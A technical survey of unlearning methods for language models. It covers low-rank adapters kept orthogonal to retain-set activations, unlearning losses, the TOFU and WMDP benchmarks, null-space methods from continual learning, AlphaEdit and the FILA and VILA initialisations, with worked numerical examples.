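# Unlearning in language models with low-rank updates kept orthogonal to retained knowledge

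## Unlearning, collateral damage and low-rank updates

Machine unlearning is the removal of chosen training data's influence from a trained model. A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The material to be unlearned may be someone's private details, a copyrighted text, or knowledge that would help a person build a weapon. It is fairly easy to make a model stop producing such material, but hard to do so without harming its other abilities. This harm is usually called collateral damage.

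Several recent methods record the vectors that pass through the model's layers on data to forget and on data to keep, and use their directions to decide where a small trainable update should start and where it may act. These methods include ReGLU, from *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (Xiao, Mo and colleagues, 2026); NSRU, from *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2026); and UUE and its low-rank variant UUE-L, from *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

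### The problem and its ideal solution

The forget set is the part of the training data D whose influence should disappear, and the retain set, in the strict sense, is the rest of D. Wang and colleagues define the ideal result as a model whose output distributions approximate those of a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Such a retain-only model cannot leak the forget set, because it was never trained on it. It also shows which abilities unlearning should remove, since any ability it lacks depended on the deleted data.

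*Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (Cha, Cho and colleagues, 2024) uses the term exact unlearning for retraining a model from scratch without the data to be forgotten. For a language model, this means repeating a run over an enormous corpus to remove perhaps a few documents. Deletion requests may also arrive one after another, and each would require a new run. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the already trained model.

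The strict retain set is also often unavailable, because storage, privacy or access rules may keep the original corpus from whoever does the unlearning. Wang and colleagues therefore assemble a substitute from text close in subject to the forget set and general text such as WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In practice, "retain set" usually means a sample that represents the knowledge and behaviour the model should keep.

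The forget set can be just as indefinite. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, consider a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article, so few documents are at issue. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, want to remove a whole domain of hazardous knowledge using limited samples from it. Nobody can list every web page that contributed to a model's knowledge of virology, so for requests of this kind nobody can train a retain-only model to use as a baseline.

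### Why forgetting spreads

In two studies, unlearning did the most damage to knowledge close to what was removed. Maini and colleagues made Llama-2-7B unlearn 5% of a set of invented authors and tracked how well its answers on other subjects matched the correct ones. Scores fell sharply on the remaining invented authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on general world facts. Li and colleagues removed hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security from Zephyr-7B. The model retained its knowledge of college biology and college computer science, but its scores on the neighbouring subjects of virology and computer security dropped heavily.

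Collateral damage comes from how these networks store what they know. A representation, or activation, is the vector of numbers that a layer receives or produces for a token. A common model treats it as a sum of directions, one for each feature present in the text, such as "is written in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed in small networks that a model can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as dimensions, so some feature directions must then overlap, and a readout along one also picks up those that overlap with it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect interference. If the direction of a fact to forget and the direction of a useful fact have a cosine of 0.3, an update that responds to the first will respond to the second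 at 30% of the strength.

Xiao and colleagues argue from superposition that the forget and retain sets are easier to separate by comparing whole subspaces of activations than by comparing individual parameters. Earlier low-rank methods looked for weights that matter to the forget set but not to the retain set, and few such weights exist if each weight serves many concepts. Superposition alone does not fully support the argument, because it consists of overlapping feature directions, which do not fall into cleanly separate subspaces either. Shi and colleagues make a distinction that gives the argument more support. A neuron can respond to several features even when the feature directions are perpendicular, if those directions are rotated away from the neuron axes. The features then look mixed in individual neurons but can be separated completely by direction. How closely real models resemble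 this case is an empirical question.

### Linear layers and LoRA

Much of a language model's computation consists of linear layers, each of which multiplies an input activation x by a weight matrix W0 to produce the output h = W0x. If training adds ΔW to the matrix, the output for x changes by ΔWx. For unlearning, Xiao and colleagues therefore require ΔWx to be close to zero when x comes from the retain set and large when x comes from the forget set.

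Full fine-tuning lets every entry of ΔW vary. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation, which freezes W0 and learns the change as a product of two thin matrices:

W = W0 + BA

If the input x has d_in numbers and the output has d_out, then A has r rows of length d_in and B has r columns of length d_out, where the rank r is small. Multiplying x by A takes the inner product of x with each row of A, which reduces x to r numbers. Multiplying the result by B gives a sum of B's columns, weighted by those r numbers. The pair of matrices is called a LoRA adapter. In the standard method, A starts with random entries and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as before. After training, an engineer can add BA to W0 so that the model runs as fast as the original, and can subtract BA later to restore W0.

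*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of parameters in an adapter as r(d_in + d_out). A rank-16 adapter for a 4096 by 4096 matrix therefore has 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 parameters, about 0.8% of the matrix's 16,777,216 entries. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

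A low-rank update can do a lot of harm even though it has few parameters. At rank one, A is a single row a and B a single column b, and the update changes the output by b multiplied by the inner product of a and the input x. At width 4096, a and b together contain 8,192 numbers, about a twentieth of one per cent as many as the full matrix. But if a points along a direction that nearly every token's activation shares, the update alters the output for nearly every token. The size of the change depends on the lengths of a and b, which the rank does not limit. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two can be enough to adapt GPT-3 to a new task, where the full rank is 12,288, so an update of that rank can also change behaviour that should stay as it is.

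Cha and colleagues tested this directly by having GPT-Neo-125M unlearn 32 memorised text sequences, either by adjusting all its weights or through ordinary LoRA adapters, with the same training loss. Within 20 passes over the data, the LoRA runs failed to forget enough. When they trained for longer or raised the learning rate until forgetting succeeded, the model lost much of its accuracy on nine classification tasks and much of its quality on four dialogue tasks, more than it lost under full fine-tuning. They attributed this to a lack of plasticity. The low-rank structure, which they had expected to stabilise training, restrained forgetting too strongly, and overcoming that restraint damaged other abilities. The model is tiny by current standards and the result concerns one loss, but it is enough to refute the idea that low rank alone protects other abilities. Ju and colleagues make the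 general point that parameter efficiency does not ensure that the directions an adapter learns avoid those that retained behaviour depends on. Something else has to steer the adapter away from them, and the methods mentioned above use the retain subspace, the span of the main directions of a layer's retain-set activations.

### The losses that drive forgetting

Making an update low-rank and orthogonal to retained knowledge restricts how it can change the model, but a training loss must still determine the change. In ordinary training, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each correct token.

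Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising this loss on the forget set. The loss has no upper limit, and lowering a token's probability from 1% to 0.01% raises it as much as lowering the probability from 100% to 1%, so gradient ascent keeps changing the model long after the model has stopped producing the text. Cha and colleagues add that gradient ascent raises the scores of all the other tokens in the vocabulary at once, whether or not they are sensible replacements.

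Gradient difference minimises the loss on the retain set minus the loss on the forget set, so the model is trained on what it should keep while it unlearns the rest. Maini and colleagues found that it does better than gradient ascent alone, though the forgetting term remains unbounded.

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, puts a floor under that term. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) derives it from preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, by keeping only the worse ones. For a forget-set answer the loss is

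(2/β) log(1 + ρ^β)

where ρ is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original, and β is a positive constant. With β = 1 the loss is 1.39 for the unchanged model and 0.02 once the answer has become a hundred times less likely. It can never go below zero, so little remains to gain from further damage, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits this lower bound with preventing the collapse that gradient ascent tends to cause. As β approaches zero the protection vanishes and NPO turns into gradient ascent, as *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

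The inverted hinge loss of Cha and colleagues is one plus the probability of the unwanted token minus the probability of the most likely alternative. A model that gives the unwanted token 90% and the alternative 5% has a loss of 1.85; swapping the two probabilities reduces the loss to 0.15. The loss cannot diverge because it lies between 0 and 2, and minimizing it shifts probability mainly to one plausible replacement.

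These four losses don't specify what the model should produce in place of the forgotten answer. Wang and colleagues call this untargeted unlearning, as opposed to targeted unlearning, in which the trainer prescribes a refusal. NSRU is targeted because it trains the model towards a safe reply that another language model wrote in advance.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works on activations instead of output probabilities. At a chosen intermediate layer, it pushes the activation of every forget-set token towards one fixed vector, a random direction u multiplied by a constant c, according to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025). A second term penalises any movement of the retain-set activations away from those of the original, frozen model. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) counts RMU among the most widely used unlearning methods and describes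 it as collapsing the forget-set representations to a single point. RMU comes from the WMDP project, and an early version of the WMDP paper includes a related method, Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), which derives its direction from a pair of prompts. Li and colleagues subtract the activation for a prompt that calls the model an expert on a hazardous topic from the activation for one that calls it a novice, then steer the forget-set activations along the difference.

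### TOFU

Maini and colleagues built TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, so that the ideal retain-only model would be available for reference. They had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 question-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all, and fine-tuned a language model on the whole set. Since no earlier training data mentions these authors, fine-tuning is the model's only source of information about them, and a second fine-tuning run without the forget set produces the retain-only model with modest compute. The benchmark has three settings, in which the model must forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data).

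TOFU scores an unlearned model on two axes. One of them, model utility, measures how well the model keeps the knowledge it should retain. It is the harmonic mean of nine scores between 0 and 1, from three measures applied to each of three sets of questions (about the remaining invented authors, real authors and world facts). The first measure is the probability of the correct answer, and the second is ROUGE, the overlap between the model's wording and the correct wording. The third comes from the truth ratio, which is the average probability of several false answers divided by the probability of a paraphrase of the true one, with each probability adjusted for length. A single low score reduces the harmonic mean much more than the ordinary average. If eight scores are 0.9 and the ninth is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.81 but model utility is 0.31.

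Forget quality measures how well the unlearned model has forgotten the forget set. For every question in that set, the evaluator computes the truth ratio under the unlearned model and under the retain-only model. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of ratios, and its p-value is the forget quality. A forget quality of 0.05, the conventional threshold, means that if both models' truth ratios came from the same distribution, a gap at least this large would arise by chance in 5% of comparisons. Below this threshold, the test distinguishes the unlearned model from the retain-only model, which never saw the authors in the forget set. A higher value means that the test failed to distinguish the two models, which does not prove that they are alike.

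Because forget quality can be extremely small, some papers report its logarithm. In base 10, the threshold of 0.05 becomes about −1.3, a perfect score of 1 becomes 0, and each drop of 1 means a p-value ten times smaller. Xiao and colleagues report log-scaled values whose magnitudes fit base 10. They give −16.9 for Llama-2-7B before any unlearning in the 10% setting. For the same kind of comparison, Maini and colleagues report a p-value of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹, which has a base-10 logarithm of −18.6 and a natural logarithm near −43.

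Scores from different settings are not comparable, however, because a test with more data detects smaller differences, and the 1% setting has 40 questions while the 10% setting has 400. By the standard large-sample formula, the largest gap between the two curves must be about 0.30 to reach the threshold with 40 questions, but only about 0.10 with 400. The same untouched Llama-2-7B, which has forgotten nothing, scores −16.9 in the 10% setting and only −2.9 in the 1% setting.

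Maini and colleagues tried four baselines, including gradient ascent and gradient difference, and none reached a forget quality above 0.05 in the 1% setting, even after ten passes over the data. In the larger settings, some reached a high forget quality by damaging the model so badly that it produced gibberish, which is why forget quality should be judged together with how well the model still works. Later methods did pass 0.05. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), for instance, reports a forget quality of 0.99 in the 1% setting.

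### WMDP and MMLU

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, with 4,157 questions in the early version of the paper. Experts wrote the questions about precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, and removed whatever they judged too sensitive to publish. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%, and successful unlearning should bring accuracy down to about that level. A score far below 25% would suggest that the model still has some knowledge of the right answers, because it avoids them more often than chance.

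MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test across academic subjects, measures general ability. It also has four options per question, so chance accuracy is 25%. Under CUT, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biosecurity questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, reducing its margin over chance from 40.5 points to 4.3. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 58.5% to 57.0%. Because MMLU averages over many subjects, the overall score can change little even when accuracy in one or two of them drops severely, as it did for this model in virology and computer security, described earlier.

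Li and colleagues use biology papers and text from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as the forget set. They then test whether the forgetting carries over to the questions, which in TOFU are themselves the forget set. They leave chemistry out of the unlearning experiments because they doubt that the benefits of unlearning it would outweigh the loss of general ability. They also collected harmless biology and computing texts for the retain set, but chose WikiText because they found that CUT works better when the retain set differs clearly in content from the forget set. With similar texts, the model risks relearning what it has just unlearned. Li and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that general encyclopaedia articles give the method little information about which virology to keep.

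## The retain subspace and two meanings of orthogonality

An adapter does not change its layer's output for a retained input x when BAx = 0. To make this hold for a whole retain set, an engineer needs a compact description of where the retained inputs lie, usually a subspace.

### The subspace and its projector

Take a layer whose inputs have d numbers, and choose k directions in that space, each of length one and all at right angles to one another. The subspace they span contains every vector that one can build by scaling and adding them. Let U be the d by k matrix with these directions as its columns. Multiplying an input x by Uᵀ gives its inner product with each direction, and multiplying the result by U reassembles the part of x that lies in the subspace. The projector onto the subspace is therefore

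P = UUᵀ

and I − P, where I is the identity matrix, projects onto the orthogonal complement. Every input splits into Px and (I − P)x. Since the two parts are perpendicular, their squared lengths add up to the squared length of x, which the literature calls its energy.

An update of the form ΔW = BA(I − P) removes Px from the input x before applying the adapter BA. If a retained input lies entirely in the subspace, (I − P)x is zero, so the layer's output stays the same whatever values A and B take during training.

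In a small example, the retain inputs are (2,0,0) and (2,1,0), and the forget input is (2,1,1). The retain inputs span the plane of the first two coordinates, so I − P keeps only the third and reduces the forget input to (0,0,1). The energy falls from 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 to 1, so one sixth of the forget input's energy remains editable.

If the forget input had been (1,1,0), it would have lain in the plane, and no update of this form could have changed the layer's output for it. Wang and colleagues state the general result for UUE that if the projector onto the allowed directions maps all forget-set activations to zero, no permitted update can change them. A stronger loss or longer training makes no difference. The update would have to be made at another layer, where the same text may produce an activation partly outside the retain subspace.

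### Estimating the subspace

The engineer runs the frozen model on the retain set and records the vectors that enter each chosen layer. For NSRU, Ju and colleagues keep one vector per example, taken at the last token of the prompt for TOFU and at the last token of the whole sequence for WMDP. UUE's activation matrices have a column for every token. Keeping one vector per example leaves less data to store and process, but the resulting projector covers the kinds of activation found at that position, and activations earlier in the text may point in other directions.

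The n recorded vectors form the columns of a d by n matrix H. A singular value decomposition (SVD) of H gives a sequence of perpendicular directions. The first captures as much of the vectors' total energy as any single direction can, and each later direction captures as much as possible of the remainder. The energy along each direction is the square of the corresponding singular value.

The eigenvectors of the Gram matrix HHᵀ are the same directions, and its eigenvalues are their energies. The Gram matrix is convenient when there are many tokens, because it is d × d however large n is, and a program can build it by adding xxᵀ for each activation x and then discarding x. It still captures the full span of the activations. If HHᵀw = 0 for some direction w, then wᵀHHᵀw, the squared length of Hᵀw, is also zero, so every recorded activation is perpendicular to w.

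Principal component analysis, the standard statistical use of this decomposition, begins by subtracting the average vector, which would be a mistake here. The average of the two retain inputs in the example is (2, 0.5, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, −0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0). A centred analysis would protect only the second coordinate, so the update could respond freely to the first, which is 2 in both inputs. Ju and colleagues leave the activations uncentred because their adapter acts on raw activations.

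The remaining choice is how many directions to protect. With enough varied text, the retain activations have at least a little energy in every direction, so protecting every direction with any energy would leave none to edit. *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) calls it unrealistic to rely on singular values being exactly zero. That paper and its successors instead use a near-null space, the directions in which the retain activations have little energy.

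### Two cut-offs and a bound on leakage

An energy threshold protects the smallest number of leading directions that together hold a chosen share of the energy. NSRU uses 90%, with at most 128 candidate directions per layer. Ju and colleagues compute the share within those candidates, so if the 128 directions held only 80% of all the energy, the protected directions would hold at least 72% of it. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, the cap leaves at least 3,968 dimensions open to the update.

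UUE has an eigenvalue threshold γ instead. It protects every direction whose Gram eigenvalue is at least γ and allows edits in the rest. This rule yields a bound on how much the update can disturb the retain set. Let E be the constrained update, let w₁, w₂, … be the eigenvectors of the Gram matrix, and let v₁, v₂, … be their eigenvalues. The total squared change in the layer's outputs over the recorded retain activations is

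‖EH‖² = v₁‖Ew₁‖² + v₂‖Ew₂‖² + …

The constraint makes Ew zero for every protected eigenvector. Each surviving term has an eigenvalue below γ, and the quantities ‖Ew‖² add up to ‖E‖², the sum of the squares of all entries in E. The total is therefore at most γ‖E‖², and taking square roots gives

‖EH‖ ≤ √γ ‖E‖

With γ = 0.01, the leaked change is at most a tenth of the update's norm. Because this bound is relative, the permitted leakage grows in proportion if training makes E larger. This matters most when little of the forget input is editable, because the update must be large to have any effect on it.

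Copying every retain example a hundred times multiplies all the eigenvalues by a hundred, so a fixed γ protects more directions, while the 90% rule protects the same ones. But the 90% rule can miss subjects that are rare in the retain set. Suppose ten of a thousand retain activations of equal norm concern a specialised subject and share a direction that the others don't use. That direction holds 1% of the energy, so the 90% rule may well discard it and leave those ten activations unprotected.

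Other papers set the cut-off differently. Wang, Li and colleagues divide the Gram matrix by the number of samples, so that its scale doesn't depend on how many there are, and allow edits in directions whose singular value is at most a chosen multiple of the smallest one. With a multiple of 50, the editable directions of ResNet-18, an image classifier, held less than 5% of the energy in every layer. *Learning in the Null Space* (2026) compares each singular value with the norm of the whole activation matrix. *Visual Prompt Tuning in Null Space for Continual Learning* (2024) puts the cut-off at the sharpest bend in the curve of singular values, where the second derivative is largest. It then adds a weighted identity matrix to the projector to loosen the protection deliberately.

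### What leakage looks like in the example

The Gram matrix of the two retain inputs has rows (8,2,0), (2,1,0) and (0,0,0). Its eigenvalues are 8.53, 0.47 and 0, which add up to the total retain energy of 9. The leading direction, roughly (0.97, 0.26, 0), holds 95% of that energy, so a 90% threshold protects only this direction. An eigenvalue threshold of γ = 1 gives the same result, while γ = 0.1 would protect both directions of the plane.

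With one protected direction, about 20% of the forget input's energy is editable, up from 17% under full protection. But about 7% of the energy of (2,0,0) and 4% of that of (2,1,0) then fall outside the protected subspace, where the update can act on them.

The table gives the norm of the smallest update that changes one output number by exactly 1 for the forget input, and the update's side effects on the outputs for the two retain inputs.

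| Protected directions | Editable share of forget energy | Norm of the update | Change for (2,0,0) | Change for (2,1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| One (90% threshold) | 20% | 0.91 | −0.19 | 0.17 |
| Two (full protection) | 17% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Without protection, the retain inputs undergo most of the change intended for the forget input, because all three vectors point in similar directions. Protecting one direction removes about three quarters of this unwanted change. The combined change for the retain inputs is then 0.26, well below the bound of 0.91 for an update of this norm with γ = 1. Full protection is better here, since it eliminates the leakage and increases the norm by only a tenth. It is seldom possible in real layers, because their retain activations rarely leave a direction as empty as the third coordinate is in this example.

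### Input side and output side

The constraint discussed so far applies to the adapter's inputs. A constraint can also apply to its outputs, and the literature describes both as orthogonality to retained knowledge. Let V hold the main directions of the layer's outputs on the retain set, as U does for its inputs. The input-side constraint, AU = 0, makes the rows of A perpendicular to the retained inputs. The output-side constraint, VᵀB = 0, makes the columns of B perpendicular to the retained outputs. NSRU and UUE constrain the input side, whereas Wang and colleagues describe ReGLU's penalty as pushing the adapter's outputs towards the orthogonal complement.

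The output-side constraint does not guarantee that retained outputs stay unchanged. Suppose a layer maps the retained input e1 = (1,0) to itself, and the adapter has B = e2 and A = e1ᵀ, where e2 = (0,1). The adapter's only output direction, e2, is perpendicular to the retained output, so the update satisfies the constraint. But A has an inner product of 1 with the retained input, so the adapter adds e2 and the output changes from e1 to e1 + e2.

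The component of the output along e1 stays the same for every possible input, including retained inputs that the sample missed. That would be enough if later layers read only that component, but they usually read the whole vector. If a later weight responds to e2, which is likely when e2 carries the content to be forgotten, retained text now triggers that response. Many models also rescale activations to a standard size between layers. The vector e1 + e2 is √2 times as long as e1, so rescaling it to the original length shrinks even the preserved component from 1 to about 0.71.

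The input-side constraint, by contrast, preserves the layer's entire output for any input inside the estimated subspace. But it guarantees nothing for inputs outside that subspace, and it doesn't limit which output directions the adapter can write to. If we swap the matrices in the example, so that B = e1 and A = e2ᵀ, the retained input e1 still produces e1. If the original layer returned a forget input (1,1) unchanged, that input now produces (2,1), so the update has written into the retained output direction. The layers above may then process the forget prompt more like retained material.

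The input-side constraint is the better of the two at preserving retained behaviour, provided the recorded activations represent that behaviour well.

### Precedents in continual learning

Continual learning trains a network on one task after another, and the usual failure is catastrophic forgetting, in which a new task erases earlier ones. Researchers there faced the same geometric problem, with old tasks in the place of the retain set. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks*, proposed orthogonal weights modification (OWM), which allows weight changes only at right angles to all inputs from earlier training. If the columns of A are those inputs (A is not an adapter matrix here), the projector is

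I − A(AᵀA + αI)⁻¹Aᵀ

where α is a small positive constant. The constant replaces the hard cut-off with a gradual one. In a direction with Gram eigenvalue v, the formula multiplies the update by α/(v + α), which is close to 0 where old inputs have much energy and equal to 1 where they have none. With α = 0.1, the example's three directions would get factors of about 0.01, 0.18 and 1.

Zeng and colleagues trained a classifier on the 1,000 categories of photographs in ImageNet, one category after another. With the projector, the classifier reached 75.2% accuracy, compared with 4.3% without the projector and 78.3% when trained on all the categories together. A pre-trained network supplied the features in all three cases. This made the task easier than unlearning in a language model, where an update to one layer can alter the inputs to every later layer.

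They also ran into the limit that applies when old and new inputs coincide. To classify the same faces by 40 attributes in sequence, the network had to learn new answers for inputs that OWM already protected. They solved this with a module that rotates the inputs according to the current task, so that the same face enters the classifier along a different direction for each attribute. Unlearning has no such task signal to separate a forget prompt from a retain prompt that produces the same activation.

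Wang, Li and colleagues showed how protection in single layers extends to a whole network. Suppose that each layer's update doesn't change its output for the inputs it originally received from the old data. The first layer reads the data itself, so its output stays the same. The next layer then receives the same input as before, so its output stays the same too. This repeats through every layer, so the network's final output for the old data is unchanged. The nonlinear functions between layers don't alter this result, because equal inputs give equal outputs.

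The argument holds only if equality is exact at every step. With a near-null space, the first layer's output changes slightly, so the next layer receives a slightly different input, and that difference may point in a direction that the next layer's projector does not protect. No comparable layer-by-layer argument works for the output-side constraint, because it allows the first layer's output to change.

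Their method, Adam-NSCL, takes the change proposed by the ordinary optimiser and projects it into the near-null space layer by layer. They proved that the projected change never points against the proposed one, so a small enough step does not work against the new task. However, the projected change can be perpendicular to the proposed one, and then the network learns nothing from that step. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) builds on the same covariance matrices and keeps the directions that the previous null space shares with a new candidate.

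### AlphaEdit

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) brought the null-space constraint to knowledge editing, which replaces individual facts in a trained model. It treats one matrix W in the model's feed-forward layers as a memory. The matrix's input, or key, encodes a subject and a relation, such as the latest Olympic Games and where they took place, and its output, or value, encodes the answer. Earlier editors such as MEMIT look for a change to W that gives the edited keys their new values, and penalise changes to the values of other keys. They therefore have to trade making the edit against preserving other facts. AlphaEdit removes the penalty and instead multiplies the change by a projector.

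To build the projector, Fang and colleagues collect keys K₀ for 100,000 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia, decompose K₀K₀ᵀ, and restrict the input side of the edit to the span of eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are at most 0.01. If those eigenvalues were exactly zero, the edited matrix would satisfy (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, where P is now the projector onto the allowed directions, so every sampled fact would keep its value.

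After 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B on CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false replacement facts, the model preferred the new answer to the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT. CounterFact also tests closely related subjects that the edits should not affect. The score on these fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, which is much better than MEMIT's 51.6% but still a large loss for a method with a proof of preservation. The proof covers keys from a random sample of Wikipedia, and such a sample contains few close neighbours of any particular edited fact.

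Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same scores on the three original models, although the edited models generated incoherent text for reasons they could not determine. They also tested beyond the original range of 3,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, all four models they tested preferred the new answer in only 48% to 49% of cases, which is about chance. By 10,000 edits, LLaMA3-8B's MMLU score had dropped from about 0.6 to near 0.1, while GPT-J's score on the edited facts had returned to 98%. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J really recovered or the measurement was misleading.

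They suggest that the edits may saturate the null space. Saturation cannot break the exact guarantee, because a sum of updates that each have no effect on K₀ also has no effect on K₀. Three other causes are possible. The damaged knowledge may lie outside the sample. The leakage through small but non-zero eigenvalues may have grown with the norm of the accumulated update, as the bound above allows. The edits may also have interfered with one another, since AlphaEdit penalises changes to earlier edits but does not rule them out. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

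AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models. After 2,000 edits, Phi-3 and Gemma-2 assigned the new CounterFact answer a higher probability than the original in only 49% and 45% of cases. Suresh and Hariharan attribute the Gemma-2 failure to a step that rescales the feed-forward layer's output, and argue that it may invalidate the assumptions behind the projection. The rescaling does break the calculation of an edit's target value, but it cannot by itself change the result for a protected key, because if the layer's output is unchanged, the rescaled output is too. It therefore explains why edits fail better than it explains any loss of protected facts.

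### OPLoRA and the weight matrix's own directions

Xiong and Xie (2025), in *OPLoRA*, applied orthogonal projection to LoRA adapters for ordinary fine-tuning, and Ju and colleagues name this as the closest precedent for NSRU among parameter-efficient methods. OPLoRA constrains both sides of the update:

ΔW = (I − U_kU_kᵀ) BA (I − V_kV_kᵀ)

The columns of U_k and V_k are the top k output and input directions in the singular value decomposition of the frozen weight matrix W0, so they come from the weights rather than from activations. W0 amplifies the input directions in V_k most, and each has a matching output direction in U_k.

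Xiong and Xie began with the output-side projector alone and showed that it does not guarantee that W0's top directions are preserved. For a top input direction v with output σu, the update can add a vector perpendicular to all the top output directions, so the output is no longer σu, as in the earlier counterexample. With projectors on both sides, the update has no effect on v, and the updated matrix keeps W0's top k pairs of input and output directions and their strengths exactly.

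OPLoRA therefore protects the dominant directions of the weight matrix, and the retained inputs need not lie along them. Suppose that W0 multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 1, and that OPLoRA protects one direction. Both projectors then leave the second coordinate open to updates, so if the retained input is e2, a permitted update can cancel its output completely. OPLoRA needs no retain data, which helps when none is available, but without that data it protects forget-set inputs along the dominant directions as much as retained ones.

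The measured benefit over ordinary LoRA was small. Xiong and Xie fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on commonsense questions, then tested it on mathematics, programming and reading comprehension. Protecting 128 directions raised the three scores by 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6 points over LoRA's, but protecting 16 gave the same scores as LoRA. The projectors increased training time by about a fifth, from 5 hours 13 minutes to 6 hours 12 minutes.

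## Choosing the directions in which an adapter starts

A standard LoRA adapter starts with random entries in A and zeros in B, so the input directions it first responds to are unrelated to the material to forget. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix, the gradient for B is GAᵀ and the gradient for A is BᵀG. While B is zero, A's gradient is also zero, so the first training step changes only B, and the resulting update responds to an input only through A's random rows. Sixteen random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space capture on average 16/4096, or about 0.4%, of an input's squared norm. Training gradually turns the rows towards more useful directions, but each extra pass over the forget set risks further damage to retained knowledge.

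Cha and colleagues saw this delay with their inverted hinge loss. When they trained all the weights of GPT-Neo-1.3B, the model met their forgetting criterion after 7.6 passes on average. With ordinary rank-16 adapters, the average rose to 20.0, the most they allowed. They attribute the delay to the combination of random initialization and low rank.

The alternative is to put part of the existing weight matrix into the adapter. The trainer chooses non-zero matrices B_init and A_init, subtracts their product from W0, and freezes the remainder:

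W_res = W0 − B_init A_init

The frozen and trainable parts still add up to W0, so the model initially behaves as before, but training begins by altering a chosen component of the original weights. Cha and colleagues took the idea from PiSSA, a fine-tuning method that moves the leading singular directions of W0 into the adapter. For unlearning, the component should be important for the forget set but not for the retain set.

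### FILA and VILA

Cha and colleagues' initialisation, FILA, looks for this component by scoring individual weights with Fisher information. To score a weight, it squares the gradient of the next-token loss on each text with respect to that weight, then averages the squares over the dataset. A high score means that a small change to the weight would noticeably change the probability the model gives those texts. Weights that help the model write grammatical English score highly on almost any text, so FILA divides each weight's score on the forget set by its score on the retain set. A weight that scores 8 on the forget set and 2 on the retain set gets a ratio of 4, while one that scores 80 on both gets a ratio of 1.

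With M as the matrix of these ratios, FILA then looks for the B and A that minimise

Σ (M_ij (W0 − BA)_ij)²

where the sum runs over all entries of the matrix. The product BA must reproduce the high-scoring weights closely and can get the others wrong. This problem generally has no closed-form solution, so Cha and colleagues simplify it by giving all the weights in a row the same importance, the square root of the sum of that row's ratios. Let D be the diagonal matrix of these row importances. A singular value decomposition of DW0, cut off at rank r, gives USVᵀ, and the starting matrices are B = D⁻¹US^½ and A = S^½Vᵀ. Each row of W0 computes one number of the layer's output. The simplified method therefore scores whole output numbers, and the input directions follow from the structure of W0.

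FILA's effect depends on the loss. With the inverted hinge loss, it reduced the number of passes on GPT-Neo-1.3B from 20.0 to 13.0, and the unlearned model's reasoning accuracy rose from 47.1% to 48.3%. With gradient difference, it reduced the number of passes from 19.3 to 7.8, but perplexity on general text, which is higher when a model predicts text worse, rose from 31.8 to 54.5, compared with 11.5 for the original model. Cha and colleagues conclude that FILA speeds up whatever the loss already does, including the divergence of gradient ascent.

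Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Fisher Information Estimation and Efficiency for LoRA-based LLM Unlearning*, raise a statistical objection to FILA and a practical one, and propose VILA in its place. The statistical objection is that a mean squared gradient equals the gradient's variance only if the mean gradient is zero. They argue that this fails for a forget set whose distribution differs from that of the full training data. VILA therefore subtracts the square of the mean:

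Var(g) = E[g²] − (E[g])²

Suppose that four forget-set texts give one weight the gradients 3, 3, 3 and 3, and another weight the gradients 3, −3, 3 and −3. FILA scores both weights 9, whereas VILA scores the first 0 and the second 9. VILA's correction yields a true variance, but it is not clear that unlearning needs one. The first weight looks like a good place to start, because its gradient is the same for all four texts.

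Kim and colleagues tested something close to this by using the size of the mean gradient as the importance score. When Llama-2-7B was trained with gradient difference to forget 10% of TOFU, the mean gave a log forget quality of −6.84, far worse than VILA's −1.18. With the inverted hinge loss, the mean did slightly better, at −0.34 against VILA's −0.40. The variance therefore has an advantage only with certain losses. They also drew the forget set at random from TOFU, so that it resembled the full data and the correction should have mattered little. VILA and FILA then forgot about equally well.

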